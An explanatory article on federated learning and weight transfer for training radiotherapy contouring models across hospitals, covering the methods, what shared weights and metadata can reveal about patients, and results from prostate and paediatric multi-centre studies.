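# Sharing model weights between hospitals: training medical AI without pooling scans, and what the weights can reveal

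## Why do hospitals want to share model weights instead of scans?

Federated learning trains one artificial intelligence model on data that several organisations hold separately. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the copy's weights, the numbers learned in training, to a central server. The server averages the weights and returns the result for another round. Hospitals have adopted the method because privacy law, research ethics and patients' consent limit how they may use medical images outside the hospital. They use it in radiotherapy planning, for example, where a model that outlines organs on a scan can save a doctor more than half an hour per patient but needs more training examples than many hospitals have.

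### Outlining organs before radiotherapy

Radiotherapy directs a high dose of radiation at a tumour while sparing the tissue around it. Before treatment, a clinician outlines the tumour and the organs at risk (healthy organs nearby whose dose must stay under a limit) on a CT or MRI scan, slice by slice. The treatment plan is based on these outlines, so mistakes in them affect the patient. Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, gathered 25 studies of how much clinicians' outlines differ when software drafts them first. They call errors in outlining tumours a major source of uncertainty in treatment, and cite work that links badly drawn organs to worse side effects.

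Outlining scans by hand is slow. In *Feasibility study of U-Net-based automatic segmentation of pelvic bone marrow*, drawing the target area after surgery for cervical cancer took 69 minutes by hand. At a workshop in Utrecht, Ding, Maspero and colleagues (2025) timed eleven radiation oncologists as they outlined the organs at risk on scans of children with kidney tumours (*Impact of deep learning on CT-based organ-at-risk delineation for flank irradiation*). Outlining by hand took 62.9 minutes on average, and correcting an AI model's outlines took 25.5. The saving was over 70% for the liver and lungs but 16% for the stomach and bowel.

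Doctors also disagree with one another. On a scale of overlap from 0 to 1, the hand-drawn pancreas outlines at the workshop scored only 0.67 against the group's consensus, while the AI-assisted ones scored 0.92. Part of that gain arose because the consensus included the AI-assisted outlines. When the comparison was instead with the outlines of one senior oncologist, who drew every organ without AI, the score still rose substantially, from 0.63 to 0.81.

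NICE's *Artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023), guidance from the body that assesses treatments for the NHS in England, allows hospitals to use models to draft outlines, provided a healthcare professional always reviews them.

### What the weights are and how training changes them

A segmentation network takes in a scan as a grid of brightness values and gives every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) a label such as liver, left kidney or neither. Many of these networks follow a 2015 design called the U-Net. *Multi-Institutional Deep Learning Modeling Without Sharing Patient Data* (Sheller, Reina and colleagues, 2018) describes the U-Net as having two halves. The first shrinks the image step by step to capture wide context, the second restores it to full size, and links between them carry fine detail across. At each step the network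 multiplies neighbouring values by fixed numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. If two networks have the same design but one outlines kidneys well and the other produces noise, they differ only in their weights.

Li, Milletari and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-preserving Federated Brain Tumour Segmentation*, used a network with about 1.2 million weights. It processed MRI in blocks of 224 × 224 × 128 voxels, or 6.4 million, so the model contained fewer numbers than a single patient's scan. A model that small can still hold detail about a few scans without holding all of them. Each hospital's training also ran for 300 rounds, producing a new set of numbers each time.

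Training starts from weights that produce useless outlines. The network labels a scan, and a formula called the loss compares the result with the doctor's outline and returns a number that is large when the two differ. nnU-Net, a widely used framework that configures a U-Net to fit a given dataset, adds two such penalties together, according to *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019): one for poor overlap and one (cross-entropy) for assigning low probability to a voxel's correct label. Over $n$ scans, training tries to make the average loss small:

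$$f(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; w)$$

Here $x_i$ is a scan, $y_i$ the doctor's outline of it, and $w$ the full list of weights. The gradient, written $\nabla \ell$, gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training therefore moves each weight a little the other way, using a small batch $b$ of scans at a time:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

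The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and in nnU-Net it starts at 0.01. At that rate, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 would become 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48, ignoring refinements used in practical systems. The computer repeats this step many thousands of times.

In these two formulas, every step depends on particular patients' scans, because $x_i$ and $y_i$ are inputs to the gradient. A hospital's model update, the difference between the weights it received and the weights it has after training, is the sum of these steps, so sharing it raises a privacy question.

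### Scoring an outline

The usual measure is the Dice score. With $P$ for the voxels that the network marked and $T$ for those that the expert marked,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|}$$

If two outlines each mark 100 voxels and share 80, their Dice score is 160/200, or 0.80. The same error lowers the score more for a small organ than for a large one. If an outline is one voxel too large on every side, the score is 0.73 for a cube-shaped organ 10 voxels wide and 0.94 for one 50 voxels wide.

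Dice also counts every misplaced voxel equally, whether it sits just outside the true edge or in another part of the body. *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy* (2018) introduced surface Dice for that reason. Surface Dice is the share of the predicted and true surfaces that agrees to within a tolerance, which is closer to how much of an outline a clinician would have to redraw. Other measures give distances in millimetres. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between the two surfaces, but researchers mostly report the 95th percentile of the gaps (HD95) so that a few stray voxels don't decide the result. The mean surface distance is the average gap.

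A network's score means little unless we know how well experts agree with each other. Sheller and colleagues cite an agreement of 0.85 between specialists for whole brain tumours on MRI, so a network that reaches 0.86 matches its reference about as well as a second specialist would.

### Too few scans, too much alike

The shortage of scans is especially severe for children's cancers. Ding, Knoll and colleagues (2026), who trained a model across hospitals in Utrecht and Heidelberg in *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation*, note that children account for less than 1% of public medical imaging datasets and that models trained on adults can do worse on children. Few hospitals treat many children. In a 2019 survey of European centres, reported in *The organization of care in pediatric radiotherapy across SIOP Europe affiliated centers*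 (Janssens, Timmermann and colleagues, 2024), 61 of the 121 departments that answered irradiated 25 or fewer children a year, and another 125 did not answer. Ding and colleagues also asked the twelve oncologists in the workshop study how many children they irradiated each year for kidney tumours. All said fewer than ten, and seven said between one and five, a rate at which a hospital would need at least twenty years to collect a hundred cases.

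More scans from the same hospital would not solve the problem, because they resemble each other. Every child in the Utrecht group lay on their back, while 32 of 81 Heidelberg scans showed a child lying on the left side. About three in ten Heidelberg scans used injected contrast, which brightens blood vessels and organs, compared with fewer than one in ten in Utrecht. Each hospital's model did worse on the other hospital's patients.

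Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Federated learning in medicine*, measured the same weakness in brain tumour models. They trained a separate model on each of ten institutions' scans and tested all of them on patients from outside the group. At one outside centre, the single-institution models averaged a Dice score of 0.67, against 0.78 for a model trained on all the scans pooled and 0.77 for a federated one. This suggests that hospitals can get most of the benefit of each other's data without sharing scans.

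Pooling scans would be technically simpler, but it runs into privacy regulation, disputes over data ownership, and the cost of storing large image collections in one place. Sheller and colleagues argue that these problems grow with the number of partners, especially across borders. Consent is a separate obstacle. According to *Privacy-preserving distributed learning of radiomics to predict overall survival and HPV status*, patients should be able to join a study while refusing to let their data leave the hospital, but a central archive cannot include those patients.

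### From probability tables to neural networks

Radiotherapy researchers started early, sending the training program to hospitals from 2013 in a Dutch, Belgian and German network called euroCAT. In *Distributed learning*, Jochems, Deist and colleagues (2016) then connected five hospitals in those countries to predict breathlessness after lung cancer treatment, using records of 287 patients. Their model was a Bayesian network rather than a neural network. It consisted of tables with entries such as the chance of breathlessness given the timing of chemotherapy. Each hospital filled in the tables from its own patients, and a central computer averaged them in proportion to patient numbers.

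The model predicted poorly. Its AUC was 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the confidence interval reached down to 0.51. But the project showed that the arrangement could run. Jochems and colleagues called the method privacy preserving only if the partners trust the central location and every hospital contributes enough patients. To test the model, though, the hospitals shared more than model parameters. They also sent back its predicted probabilities together with the patients' actual outcomes.

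Most later work builds on a method that Google developed for phones. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and a procedure called federated averaging, in which each device takes many training steps before a server averages the weights. They developed this approach partly because even an "anonymized" dataset can expose people when combined with other data.

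In 2018 Sheller and colleagues, at Intel and the University of Pennsylvania, reported the first federated training on medical images. Their model had a Dice score of 0.852 for brain tumours, against 0.862 for pooled training. A year later Li and colleagues, at Nvidia and King's College London, used scans from 13 institutions and added noise to what each one sent. Nvidia announced this as the "first privacy-preserving federated learning system for medical image analysis". The claim to be first rests on the word "privacy-preserving", because the 2018 team had already done federated training but left adding noise for later. Neither team linked real hospitals. Both simulated a network by dividing BraTS, a public collection of brain scans, according to the hospital each scan came from.

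### What stays in the hospital and what may leak

Federated learning guarantees that scans stay in the hospital, because hospitals share only model weights. People often make the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about the patients from those weights. Li and colleagues write that sharing only weights keeps patient data private, then warn within a page that an attacker might reconstruct training examples from the model.

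McMahan and colleagues point out that a model update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. This limit still allows an update to reveal everything in a scan. They give the example of a simple text model with a separate input for each word. Its gradient is non-zero only for words that the user typed, so the update amounts to a list of them. They expected summed updates from an image network to be harder to attack, though attacks would still be possible.

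An attacker could use a model or an update to reconstruct an image that resembles a patient's scan, determine whether a given person's scan was in the training data, or infer an attribute they did not already know, such as a child's missing kidney. Inferring an attribute counts as a leak about training patients when it works better for them than for strangers. Otherwise, it may reflect ordinary medical knowledge. For example, an outsider can learn from a model that a certain pattern on a scan usually goes with a certain disease, and apply that to anyone, including people who never took part.

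How much an attacker learns by confirming that a person's scan was in the training data depends on whose scans were eligible. This can seem the mildest of these risks, because the attacker typically needs the scan, or something close to it, to run the test. But every child whose scans Ding and colleagues used in Utrecht and Heidelberg had a kidney tumour or an abdominal neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells, and had received radiotherapy. Showing that a child's scan was among them would therefore reveal that the child had one of these two cancers, and roughly where and when the treatment took place. If a model were trained on every abdominal CT at a large hospital, membership would reveal little more than that the person had a scan. Researchers have worried about this since the method was first used in medicine. In 2018, Sheller and colleagues described noise as a way to obscure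 whether particular samples were in an institution's dataset.

How much an attacker can do also depends on what they have access to. Whoever runs the server receives each hospital's update separately in every round and usually knows who sent it. A partner hospital receives only the average, but it knows its own contribution. If there are only two partners and the patient numbers are known, either one can subtract its own weights from a plain average and recover the other's. A later recipient, such as a company or a hospital that joins afterwards, has only the finished model. If the researchers publish the weights, as Ding and colleagues do, anyone can obtain that model.

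The remaining observer is an insider, such as an administrator at a hospital or at the service that relays the files. Staff who can already open the scans gain nothing from the weights, so the concern is people who can access stored updates but aren't allowed to see the images. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to keep an update once the server has applied it. A project that deletes its updates gives such an insider far fewer of them to examine than one that archives every round.

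## How does a model learn from several hospitals without the scans moving?

Hospitals can train a shared model in two ways without moving their scans. Each hospital can train its own copy at the same time, and a server can then average the copies, or the hospitals can pass a single copy around and train it in turn. The choice affects how well the model learns and determines who sees the weights just after a single hospital has trained them on its own scans.

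### One round of federated averaging

Before training starts, the hospitals agree on a network design and on settings such as the number of rounds. *OpenFL* (Foley, Sheller and colleagues, 2022) describes open-source software that puts these settings in a text file. Every hospital receives the file and the code in advance. The server can request only the tasks that the file defines, so a hospital's IT staff can check what will run on their machines.

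A round of federated averaging has four steps:

1. The server sends the current weights to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own scans for an agreed number of epochs. An epoch is normally one pass over the training scans.
3. Each hospital sends its new weights back to the server.
4. The server averages them, and the average becomes the starting point for the next round.

If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ training scans and returns the weights $w_k$, and the hospitals have $n$ scans between them, the average is

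$$w = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

In the project that linked Utrecht and Heidelberg, Ding and colleagues had 171 training scans in Utrecht and 49 in Heidelberg. Suppose that after a round of training, one particular weight is 0.40 in Utrecht and 0.60 in Heidelberg (invented values). The server computes

$$\frac{171}{220} \times 0.40 + \frac{49}{220} \times 0.60 = 0.3109 + 0.1336 = 0.4445$$

and does the same for every other weight in the network. A plain mean would have been 0.50, so Utrecht's larger collection pulls the result towards its own value. Ding and colleagues also tried counting the two hospitals equally, but they trained their final model with the standard formula.

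The formula weights hospitals by their scans because the average loss over all the scans is itself a weighted sum of the hospitals' average losses, $F_k$:

$$f(w) = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, F_k(w)$$

If each hospital took a single gradient step using all its scans, averaging the results would give the same weights as one step on the pooled scans. But the hospitals would have to exchange weights after every step. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, taking many steps between exchanges cut the number of exchanges by a factor of 10 to 100. A hospital with 200 scans that trains for five epochs in batches of two takes 500 steps before the server averages its weights with those of the other hospitals.

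When hospitals train for several steps between exchanges, federated training no longer matches pooled training exactly. After the first step, each hospital computes gradients from its own version of the weights, and that version drifts towards fitting the local patients. The drift is larger when the hospitals' scans differ more or when the hospitals train for longer between exchanges.

Averaging weights depends on the models having a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 images. When the two networks started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When they started from the same random weights, the average did better on the full dataset than either network alone. One reason is that two networks can do a task equally well with their internal features in a different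 order. Averaging them weight by weight then mixes unrelated numbers. Federated averaging avoids this because every hospital starts each round from the same weights.

Those first weights can come from earlier training instead of being random. Ding and colleagues started from a model that Utrecht had already trained alone for 250 epochs. They then ran federated training for 1,000 epochs, exchanging weights every five epochs, for a total of 200 exchanges.

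### Passing one model from hospital to hospital

Hospitals can do without the server by sending the model directly to one another. Chang, Balachandar and colleagues (2017), in *Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks*, compared two ways of doing this. In single weight transfer, each hospital trains the model once, until it stops improving on validation images, then sends it to the next. In cyclic weight transfer, each hospital trains the model for only a few epochs before passing it on, and the model circulates through the hospitals many times.

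Chang and colleagues divided retinal photographs from 6,000 patients among four simulated institutions and trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease. Half the test images showed disease, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Models trained at one institution averaged 56.3% accuracy. Passing a model through each institution once (single weight transfer) raised accuracy to 68.1%, and passing it around repeatedly (cyclic transfer), moving it after every epoch, raised it to 77.3%. Training on the pooled images reached 78.7%. More frequent transfers helped a little. Accuracy averaged 77.5% when the model moved every one, two or four epochs, and 76.1% when it moved every five, ten or twenty.

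They then divided the same number of patients among twenty institutions, with 300 each. A model trained at one institution did no better than guessing, while cyclic transfer across all twenty matched pooled training. This is encouraging for rare diseases. However, the simulated institutions were unusually easy to train across because they all had the same number of patients and the same share of disease, and they hardly differed in any other way, since they came from a random division of one dataset.

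*HarmonyTM*, a study of Parkinson's disease classification, simulated a much larger chain, with 83 centres, 21 of which had fewer than five datasets to train on. The model went around the chain 30 times, and changing the order of the centres each time imitated the shuffling of data in pooled training.

### Why the model forgets earlier hospitals

While the model trains at one hospital, the loss measures errors only on that hospital's scans. If a change to the weights improves outlines there but ruins them at the previous hospital, the gradient doesn't reflect the damage. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. Cyclic transfer limits it by keeping visits short and returning to each hospital, but performance still rises and falls as the model moves between hospitals.

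Forgetting is mild when the hospitals' images are alike. In *A Survey of Incremental Transfer Learning*, Huang, Bert and colleagues (2023) first tested this with everyday photographs divided among five simulated centres. Cyclic transfer reached 56.2% accuracy, close to the 57.3% of pooled training. When they added noise to the fifth centre's images, cyclic transfer fell to 50.2% and pooled training only to 55.6%.

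The same pattern appeared in brain tumour MRI. Three of the four centres used one scan sequence, and the fourth used another that shows less contrast between grey and white matter. After the model trained at the fourth centre, its Dice score at the first centre dropped sharply.

One remedy, called learning without forgetting, adds a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{seg}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{KD}}$$

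The segmentation loss, $L_{\text{seg}}$, is the usual penalty for differing from the local doctor's outline. The knowledge distillation loss, $L_{\text{KD}}$, is a penalty for differing from the model as it arrived. To compute it, the hospital keeps a frozen copy of the incoming model, called the teacher, and runs both the teacher and the model in training on the same local scan. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much $L_{\text{KD}}$ counts.

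The method needs no scans from earlier hospitals. In *Learning without Forgetting* (2016), the old network's outputs on new images replace the old data, and a larger $\lambda$ favours the old task over the new one. Huang, Khodabakhshi and colleagues (2024) set $\lambda$ to 0.1 when they passed a model from Erlangen to Zurich in *Multicenter Privacy-Preserving Model Training for Deep Learning Brain Metastases Autosegmentation*.

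For a single voxel, the distillation loss compares two sets of probabilities, where $p_c$ is the teacher's probability for label $c$ and $q_c$ is the current model's:

$$L_{\text{KD}} = \sum_{c} p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. Researchers usually soften the probabilities first by dividing the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) uses a temperature of 2, following the original method. With raw scores of 2 for "tumour" and 0 for "healthy", this changes the probabilities from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27. Softening gives the less likely label more influence, so the comparison also covers how sure the teacher was.

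In the 2023 survey, Huang and colleagues repeated each brain tumour experiment 30 times. Plain cyclic transfer averaged a Dice score of 0.671. Adding the distillation loss raised it to 0.735, close to the 0.738 from pooled training. With single weight transfer, the score rose only from 0.656 to 0.664. Three other techniques, which penalise changes to the weights that mattered most at earlier centres, gave no significant improvement.

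The distillation loss is also limited because the hospital computes it only on local scans. If none of those scans uses injected contrast, for example, nothing directly protects the model's ability to outline organs on contrast scans. A weak teacher is another problem. With the photographs, single weight transfer worked better when the first centre supplied an accurate model.

The order of visits mattered too. In the photograph experiments, the distillation loss significantly improved accuracy when the noisy centre came last, but not when it came third. Huang and colleagues suggest that an unusual centre early in the sequence leaves later centres with a poor model to build on. They recommend placing such centres at the end, and identifying them from their scanners or from trial runs. Leaving the noisy centre out altogether lowered accuracy from 49.9% to 47.6% in single transfer with the distillation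 loss.

### How the methods compared in 2020

In their 2020 study of brain tumour outlining, Sheller and colleagues also tested both kinds of weight transfer. They again simulated the hospitals by dividing the BraTS collection according to where each scan came from. The largest institution had 88 of the 210 patients and the smallest had four. The table gives average Dice scores on further patients from the same collection and on an institution left out of training.

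| Training method | Further patients | Left-out institution |
|---|---|---|
| One institution alone (average of ten) | 0.732 | not tested |
| Single weight transfer | 0.833 | 0.785 |
| Cyclic transfer, final model picked at random from the candidates | 0.840 | 0.804 |
| Cyclic transfer, final model picked using every institution's scores | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Federated averaging | 0.858 | 0.835 |
| Pooled scans | 0.863 | 0.840 |

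Sheller and colleagues concluded that federated averaging was the best way to collaborate without sharing scans, but its lead over cyclic transfer depended mostly on how they picked the final model. Because performance fluctuates during cyclic transfer, the last version may perform poorly. Only the institution that trained a version and the one that receives it ever have that version, so nobody can score it on every institution's patients.

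Sheller and colleagues had each institution keep the version of the model that did best on its own validation patients. Picking one of these versions at random gave mediocre results. Having every institution score all of them brought cyclic transfer within 0.004 of federated averaging, but required extra communication. Cyclic transfer's results on left-out institutions still varied about twice as much from run to run as federated averaging's.

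Federated averaging needed 2.26 times as many epochs as pooled training to produce its final model. The study tested weight transfer without protection against forgetting, so it doesn't show how federated averaging compares with the improved version of weight transfer that Huang and colleagues later tested.

### With or without a server

Some groups prefer weight transfer to a central server because the hospitals deal with each other as equals. In their 2023 survey, Huang and colleagues argue that a central server is expensive to build and requires a lot of communication. Google needed one to coordinate huge numbers of phones with little computing power, whereas a medical collaboration usually has a few hospitals with adequate computers. In their 2024 study, they add that a server is technically difficult, takes more management and creates an implicit hierarchy, which may put off institutions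 that see themselves as peers.

The concern about hierarchy has some basis because every hospital must trust whoever runs the server, as Foley and colleagues acknowledge, and the operator may be one of the partners. In Ding and colleagues' project, the server was in the Utrecht hospital's network. The argument about cost is less clear-cut, since averaging takes little computing. Most of the work is setting up a machine that all the hospitals can reach and trust.

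A server lets the hospitals train at the same time instead of taking turns. At the speeds Ding and colleagues report, five epochs took about 14 minutes in Heidelberg and 7 in Utrecht. A federated round therefore takes about 14 minutes of training, while a cycle of turns would take about 21. With ten hospitals, a cycle would take several times as long as a round, though the two do not improve the model by the same amount.

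Using a server also means that no hospital has to train last. Sheller and colleagues found that single weight transfer strongly favours the final institution, while averaging offsets each institution's bias at the end of every round. A server also makes it easier to choose a final model, because each hospital can test the averaged model it receives on its own patients and return a score, and the server can combine all the scores for that model. The server can also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the hospitals' updates.

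### What leaves a hospital besides the weights

Descriptions of federated learning often state that hospitals share only model weights. In practice, they may also send several other kinds of information:

- **Sample counts.** The server needs the number of training scans at each hospital to compute the weighted average.
- **Validation scores.** Hospitals report how well the model does on their own patients. In Sheller and colleagues' study, the institution with four patients set aside at most one of them for validation at a time, so its score described a single person's scan.
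- **Optimiser state.** Many projects train with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight using running averages of its recent gradients and their squares. Sheller and colleagues had the server average these numbers along with the weights. They add two numbers for every weight, and one of the two summarises recent gradients directly.
- **Normalisation statistics.** Some networks include a step called batch normalisation, which stores the average and spread of each internal feature over the training images. These values normally travel in the same file as the weights. Huang and colleagues note that attackers trying to rebuild detailed images need accurate statistics of this kind.
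- **Dataset fingerprints.** These are summaries of scan size, voxel spacing and brightness, which nnU-Net uses to configure itself.
- **Facts about the patients as a group.** Ding and colleagues shared how patients lay in the scanner, and rotated training images so that the model would see more positions.

Most of these items reveal little about any one patient, but they can make the weights easier to interpret.

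### Giving every hospital the same network

A server can average two networks only if their weights match up one for one. nnU-Net makes this difficult because it may configure a different network for each hospital's data. In *Federated nnU-Net for Privacy-Preserving Medical Image Segmentation*, Skorupko, Avgoustidis and colleagues (2025) show this with four collections of breast MRI. For one collection, nnU-Net configured a seven-stage network that processes images in patches of 256 × 256 pixels. For another, with finer images, it configured an eight-stage network with patches of 512 × 512.

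The first solution is to merge the fingerprints once, before training. Each hospital computes its own and sends it to the server, which combines them and returns one global fingerprint. Every hospital then derives its network design from the global fingerprint. If they all use the same memory limit, they normally arrive at the same design.

The server combines each part of the fingerprint in its own way:

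| Part of the fingerprint | How the server combines it |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest brightness | Takes the overall highest and lowest |
| Mean, median, standard deviation and extreme percentiles of brightness | Averages them in proportion to sample counts |
| Typical change in image size after cropping | Averages it in proportion to sample counts |
| Image dimensions after cropping, and voxel spacing | Joins the hospitals' lists end to end |

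The averaged values only approximate those of the pooled scans. Suppose two equally large hospitals have mean brightness values of 0 and 100, each with a standard deviation of 10. The average of the two standard deviations is 10, but the standard deviation of the pooled scans would be about 51. This matters less when hospitals' images are similar, as in Utrecht and Heidelberg, where brightness in the outlined organs largely overlapped.

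The joined lists of image dimensions and voxel spacings have one entry per scan, so the global fingerprint that every hospital receives contains a short technical description of each scan in the project. The highest and lowest brightness values also come from individual scans. None of this names a patient, but it is more detailed than the word "summary" suggests.

Skorupko and colleagues' second solution, asymmetric federated averaging, avoids sharing fingerprints. Each hospital lets nnU-Net design a network for its own data. In every round, the server averages the layers that have the same name and dimensions in all the networks and sends the averages back. Each hospital keeps its own version of the remaining layers. The published formula is a plain mean that doesn't account for sample counts, so the weight in the Utrecht and Heidelberg example would be 0.50 instead of 0.4445.

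Merging fingerprints usually gave better outlines than asymmetric averaging. In simulations with the smallest breast MRI collection, the Dice score was 0.551 for a model trained on that collection alone, 0.620 with asymmetric averaging, 0.660 with merged fingerprints and 0.675 with pooled scans. Asymmetric averaging did better when image resolution varied widely. Skorupko and colleagues trained models on fetal ultrasound from Algeria, Egypt, Malawi and Spain, where the Spanish images had more than twice the resolution of the others in each direction. On images from Sierra Leone, which were not used in training, asymmetric averaging scored 0.851, compared with 0.809 for merged fingerprints and 0.804 for pooled training. They attribute this to letting Spain keep a network suited to its own images.

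Asymmetric averaging still reveals something about the local data, because the server receives each hospital's network, and the network's number of layers partly depends on the scans it was designed for. Ding and colleagues mention a simpler alternative, in which every hospital uses the design that nnU-Net chose for the largest one. The configuration then reveals information only about the largest hospital's data.

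### Who sees what

In federated averaging, the server has access to every hospital's update, and if there are only two partners, each can also recover the other's weights. In the worked example, Heidelberg knows its own value of 0.60, the average of 0.4445 and both sample counts, so it can calculate Utrecht's value as (220 × 0.4445 − 49 × 0.60) / 171 = 0.40. Heidelberg also received Utrecht's weights directly at the start, when Utrecht had trained the model alone.

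Weight transfer removes the server but exposes a hospital's weights to the next hospital. In single transfer, the second hospital receives a model trained only on the first hospital's patients. In a cycle of three or more, the receiving hospital doesn't know what weights the previous hospital started from, so it can't isolate that hospital's update by itself. It can calculate only the combined change that all the others have made since its last turn. But if the hospitals before and after a given hospital compare what they sent and received, they can calculate its update exactly. In a cycle of two, each hospital can calculate the other's update by itself.

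The table assumes that the hospitals add no noise and don't use secure aggregation.

| Method | What the server sees | What other hospitals see | What someone with only the finished model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Every hospital's update in every round, sample counts and any scores | The average in every round; with two partners, each other's weights by subtraction | The final average |
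| Federated averaging with merged fingerprints | The same, plus each hospital's fingerprint | The same, plus the merged fingerprint with an entry for each scan | The final average and the network design |
| Asymmetric averaging | Every hospital's update in every round and its network design | The average of the matching layers | One hospital's network, including layers trained only on its scans |
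| Single weight transfer | No server | The next hospital sees the weights as its neighbour left them; the second sees a model trained on one hospital's scans | The weights as the last hospital left them |
| Cyclic weight transfer | No server | The next hospital sees its neighbour's weights in every cycle; with two partners, it can calculate the exact update | The version that the hospitals chose to keep |

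## Does weight sharing improve automatic contouring in radiotherapy?

Weight sharing helps most when a model has to outline organs or tumours on another hospital's patients. On a hospital's own patients, a shared model usually scores about the same as one the hospital trained alone. Pooling the scans tends to work slightly better than sharing weights, but few researchers have tried both on the same task. Most of those who did simulated the hospitals by dividing up existing collections of scans.

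### An early test on prostate scans

Sarma, Harmon and colleagues (2021), in *Federated learning improves site performance in multicenter deep learning without data sharing*, trained a neural network to outline the whole prostate on MRI scans at three American institutions: the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), SUNY Upstate Medical University and the National Cancer Institute (NCI). Each institution used scans of 100 patients, 80 for training and 20 for testing. The outlines were intended for diagnosis and guided procedures, but radiotherapy planning needs them too.

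The institutions deliberately did not standardize their scans or outlining methods. UCLA's slices were 1.5 mm thick and the others' were 3 mm, and half of the NCI's patients were scanned with a receiver coil in the rectum. The table gives average Dice scores. The last column covers 343 scans from PROSTATEx, a public collection not used in training.

| Model | NCI patients | SUNY patients | UCLA patients | PROSTATEx |
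|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI alone | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.720 | 0.872 |
| SUNY alone | 0.887 | 0.906 | 0.768 | 0.838 |
| UCLA alone | 0.777 | 0.575 | 0.883 | 0.812 |
| Federated | 0.920 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.889 |

UCLA's model scored 0.883 on its own patients but 0.575 on SUNY's, where the federated model scored 0.880. SUNY's own model scored 0.906 on SUNY's patients, so the hospital would have lost accuracy on them by switching to the federated model. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that they could not show a benefit on a hospital's own patients. They think the task was too easy, since every local model already did well on its own hospital's patients.

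On the public collection, the federated model beat the best local model by 0.017 and the worst by 0.077. A hospital that adopts another hospital's model doesn't know whether it is getting the best or the worst until it tests the model on its own patients.

The federated model was also more consistent. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.036 over the 60 test patients, compared with 0.074 to 0.178 for the local models, so it produced fewer very poor outlines. The team didn't train a model on pooled scans, so we can't tell how much accuracy the institutions lost by keeping their scans apart.

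### Children's abdominal organs in Utrecht and Heidelberg

In 2026, Ding and colleagues reported a radiotherapy test on 310 CT scans of 272 children from Utrecht and Heidelberg. They trained nnU-Net to outline 19 structures and scored it on the nine that doctors outline most often: both kidneys, both lungs, the heart, liver, spleen and pancreas, and the stomach and bowel as one structure. They kept 36 scans from Utrecht and 24 from Heidelberg for testing.

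The hospitals' firewalls blocked a direct connection, so Heidelberg uploaded its weights to a cloud storage service. A program inside the Utrecht network then downloaded them for the server. The averaged weights went back the same way. Transfers took less than 3% of the total training time.

The Heidelberg model lost more accuracy than the Utrecht model when tested at the other hospital. It scored below the federated model for seven of the nine organs in Utrecht, while the Utrecht model scored significantly below the federated model for at least four in Heidelberg. The Utrecht model probably lost less accuracy because it was trained on more than three times as many scans.

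The federated model performed about as well as each hospital's own model on that hospital's patients. In Heidelberg, it raised the Dice score for the right kidney by 0.06. In Utrecht, its score for the lungs was lower by less than 0.001. Across both sets of test patients, its mean Dice score was 0.003 to 0.007 higher than those of the local models. The mean distance between the predicted and true surfaces fell by 0.16 to 0.39 mm, which is less than the typical slice thickness of 2 mm in Utrecht and 3 mm in Heidelberg.

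One reported result doesn't fit these averages. Ding and colleagues write that, on Utrecht's patients, the federated model improved the Dice score for the stomach and bowel by 0.19 over the Utrecht model. With nine organs, this alone would raise the mean on those patients by 0.19/9, or about 0.021. Averaged over all 60 test scans, it would add about 0.013, roughly twice the largest mean gain they report. Losses elsewhere don't explain the gap, because only the lung scores fell in Utrecht, and they barely changed. A gain of 0.019 would fit, so the decimal point is most likely misplaced.

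#### False kidneys and missed kidneys

Some of these children had lost a kidney to surgery, and a model may outline the missing kidney as if it were still there. Among 16 patients with one kidney, the federated model made this error in two, the Utrecht model in three and the Heidelberg model in ten. The model trained by sharing weights made this error much less often than Heidelberg's, but a difference of one patient is too small to show any benefit over Utrecht's.

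The Dice score is a poor measure of this kind of error. If the organ is absent, there is nothing to overlap with, so the score is 0 whether the model marks ten stray voxels or a whole kidney. If the model correctly marks nothing, the score is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. Counting false kidneys separately is more informative.

The federated model also missed the left kidney completely on three Heidelberg scans, which came from two children. One child's kidney lay unusually low, near the hip, and all three models labelled it as bowel. The other child, who had a very small left kidney, was scanned once with injected contrast and once without. The kidney was visible on both scans, but the federated model labelled it as bowel each time. If nobody corrected the outline, the treatment plan would apply the dose limit for bowel to a kidney.

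#### How much came from sharing weights

Ding and colleagues also rotated the test scans to imitate children lying in four positions. The federated and Heidelberg models' Dice scores changed by no more than 0.016, while the Utrecht model's score fell by more than 0.3 when the scans imitated a child lying on the right side or face down.

Most of that difference arose because the team had rotated the training images for the federated and Heidelberg models through all four positions. When they trained a federated model without these rotations, it also failed on patients lying on their right side or face down, positions that neither hospital's training scans included. Utrecht could have rotated its own images without exchanging weights, although it might not have thought to without knowing how Heidelberg's patients lay.

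The two hospitals' training outlines were not fully independent either. Where Heidelberg's doctors had not outlined an organ, the team used models partly trained on Utrecht's patients to outline it, then had the results reviewed and corrected. This could make the two hospitals look more alike than they are. The team also didn't train a pooled model for comparison, and it didn't test the federated model at a third hospital, so the model's accuracy elsewhere is unknown.

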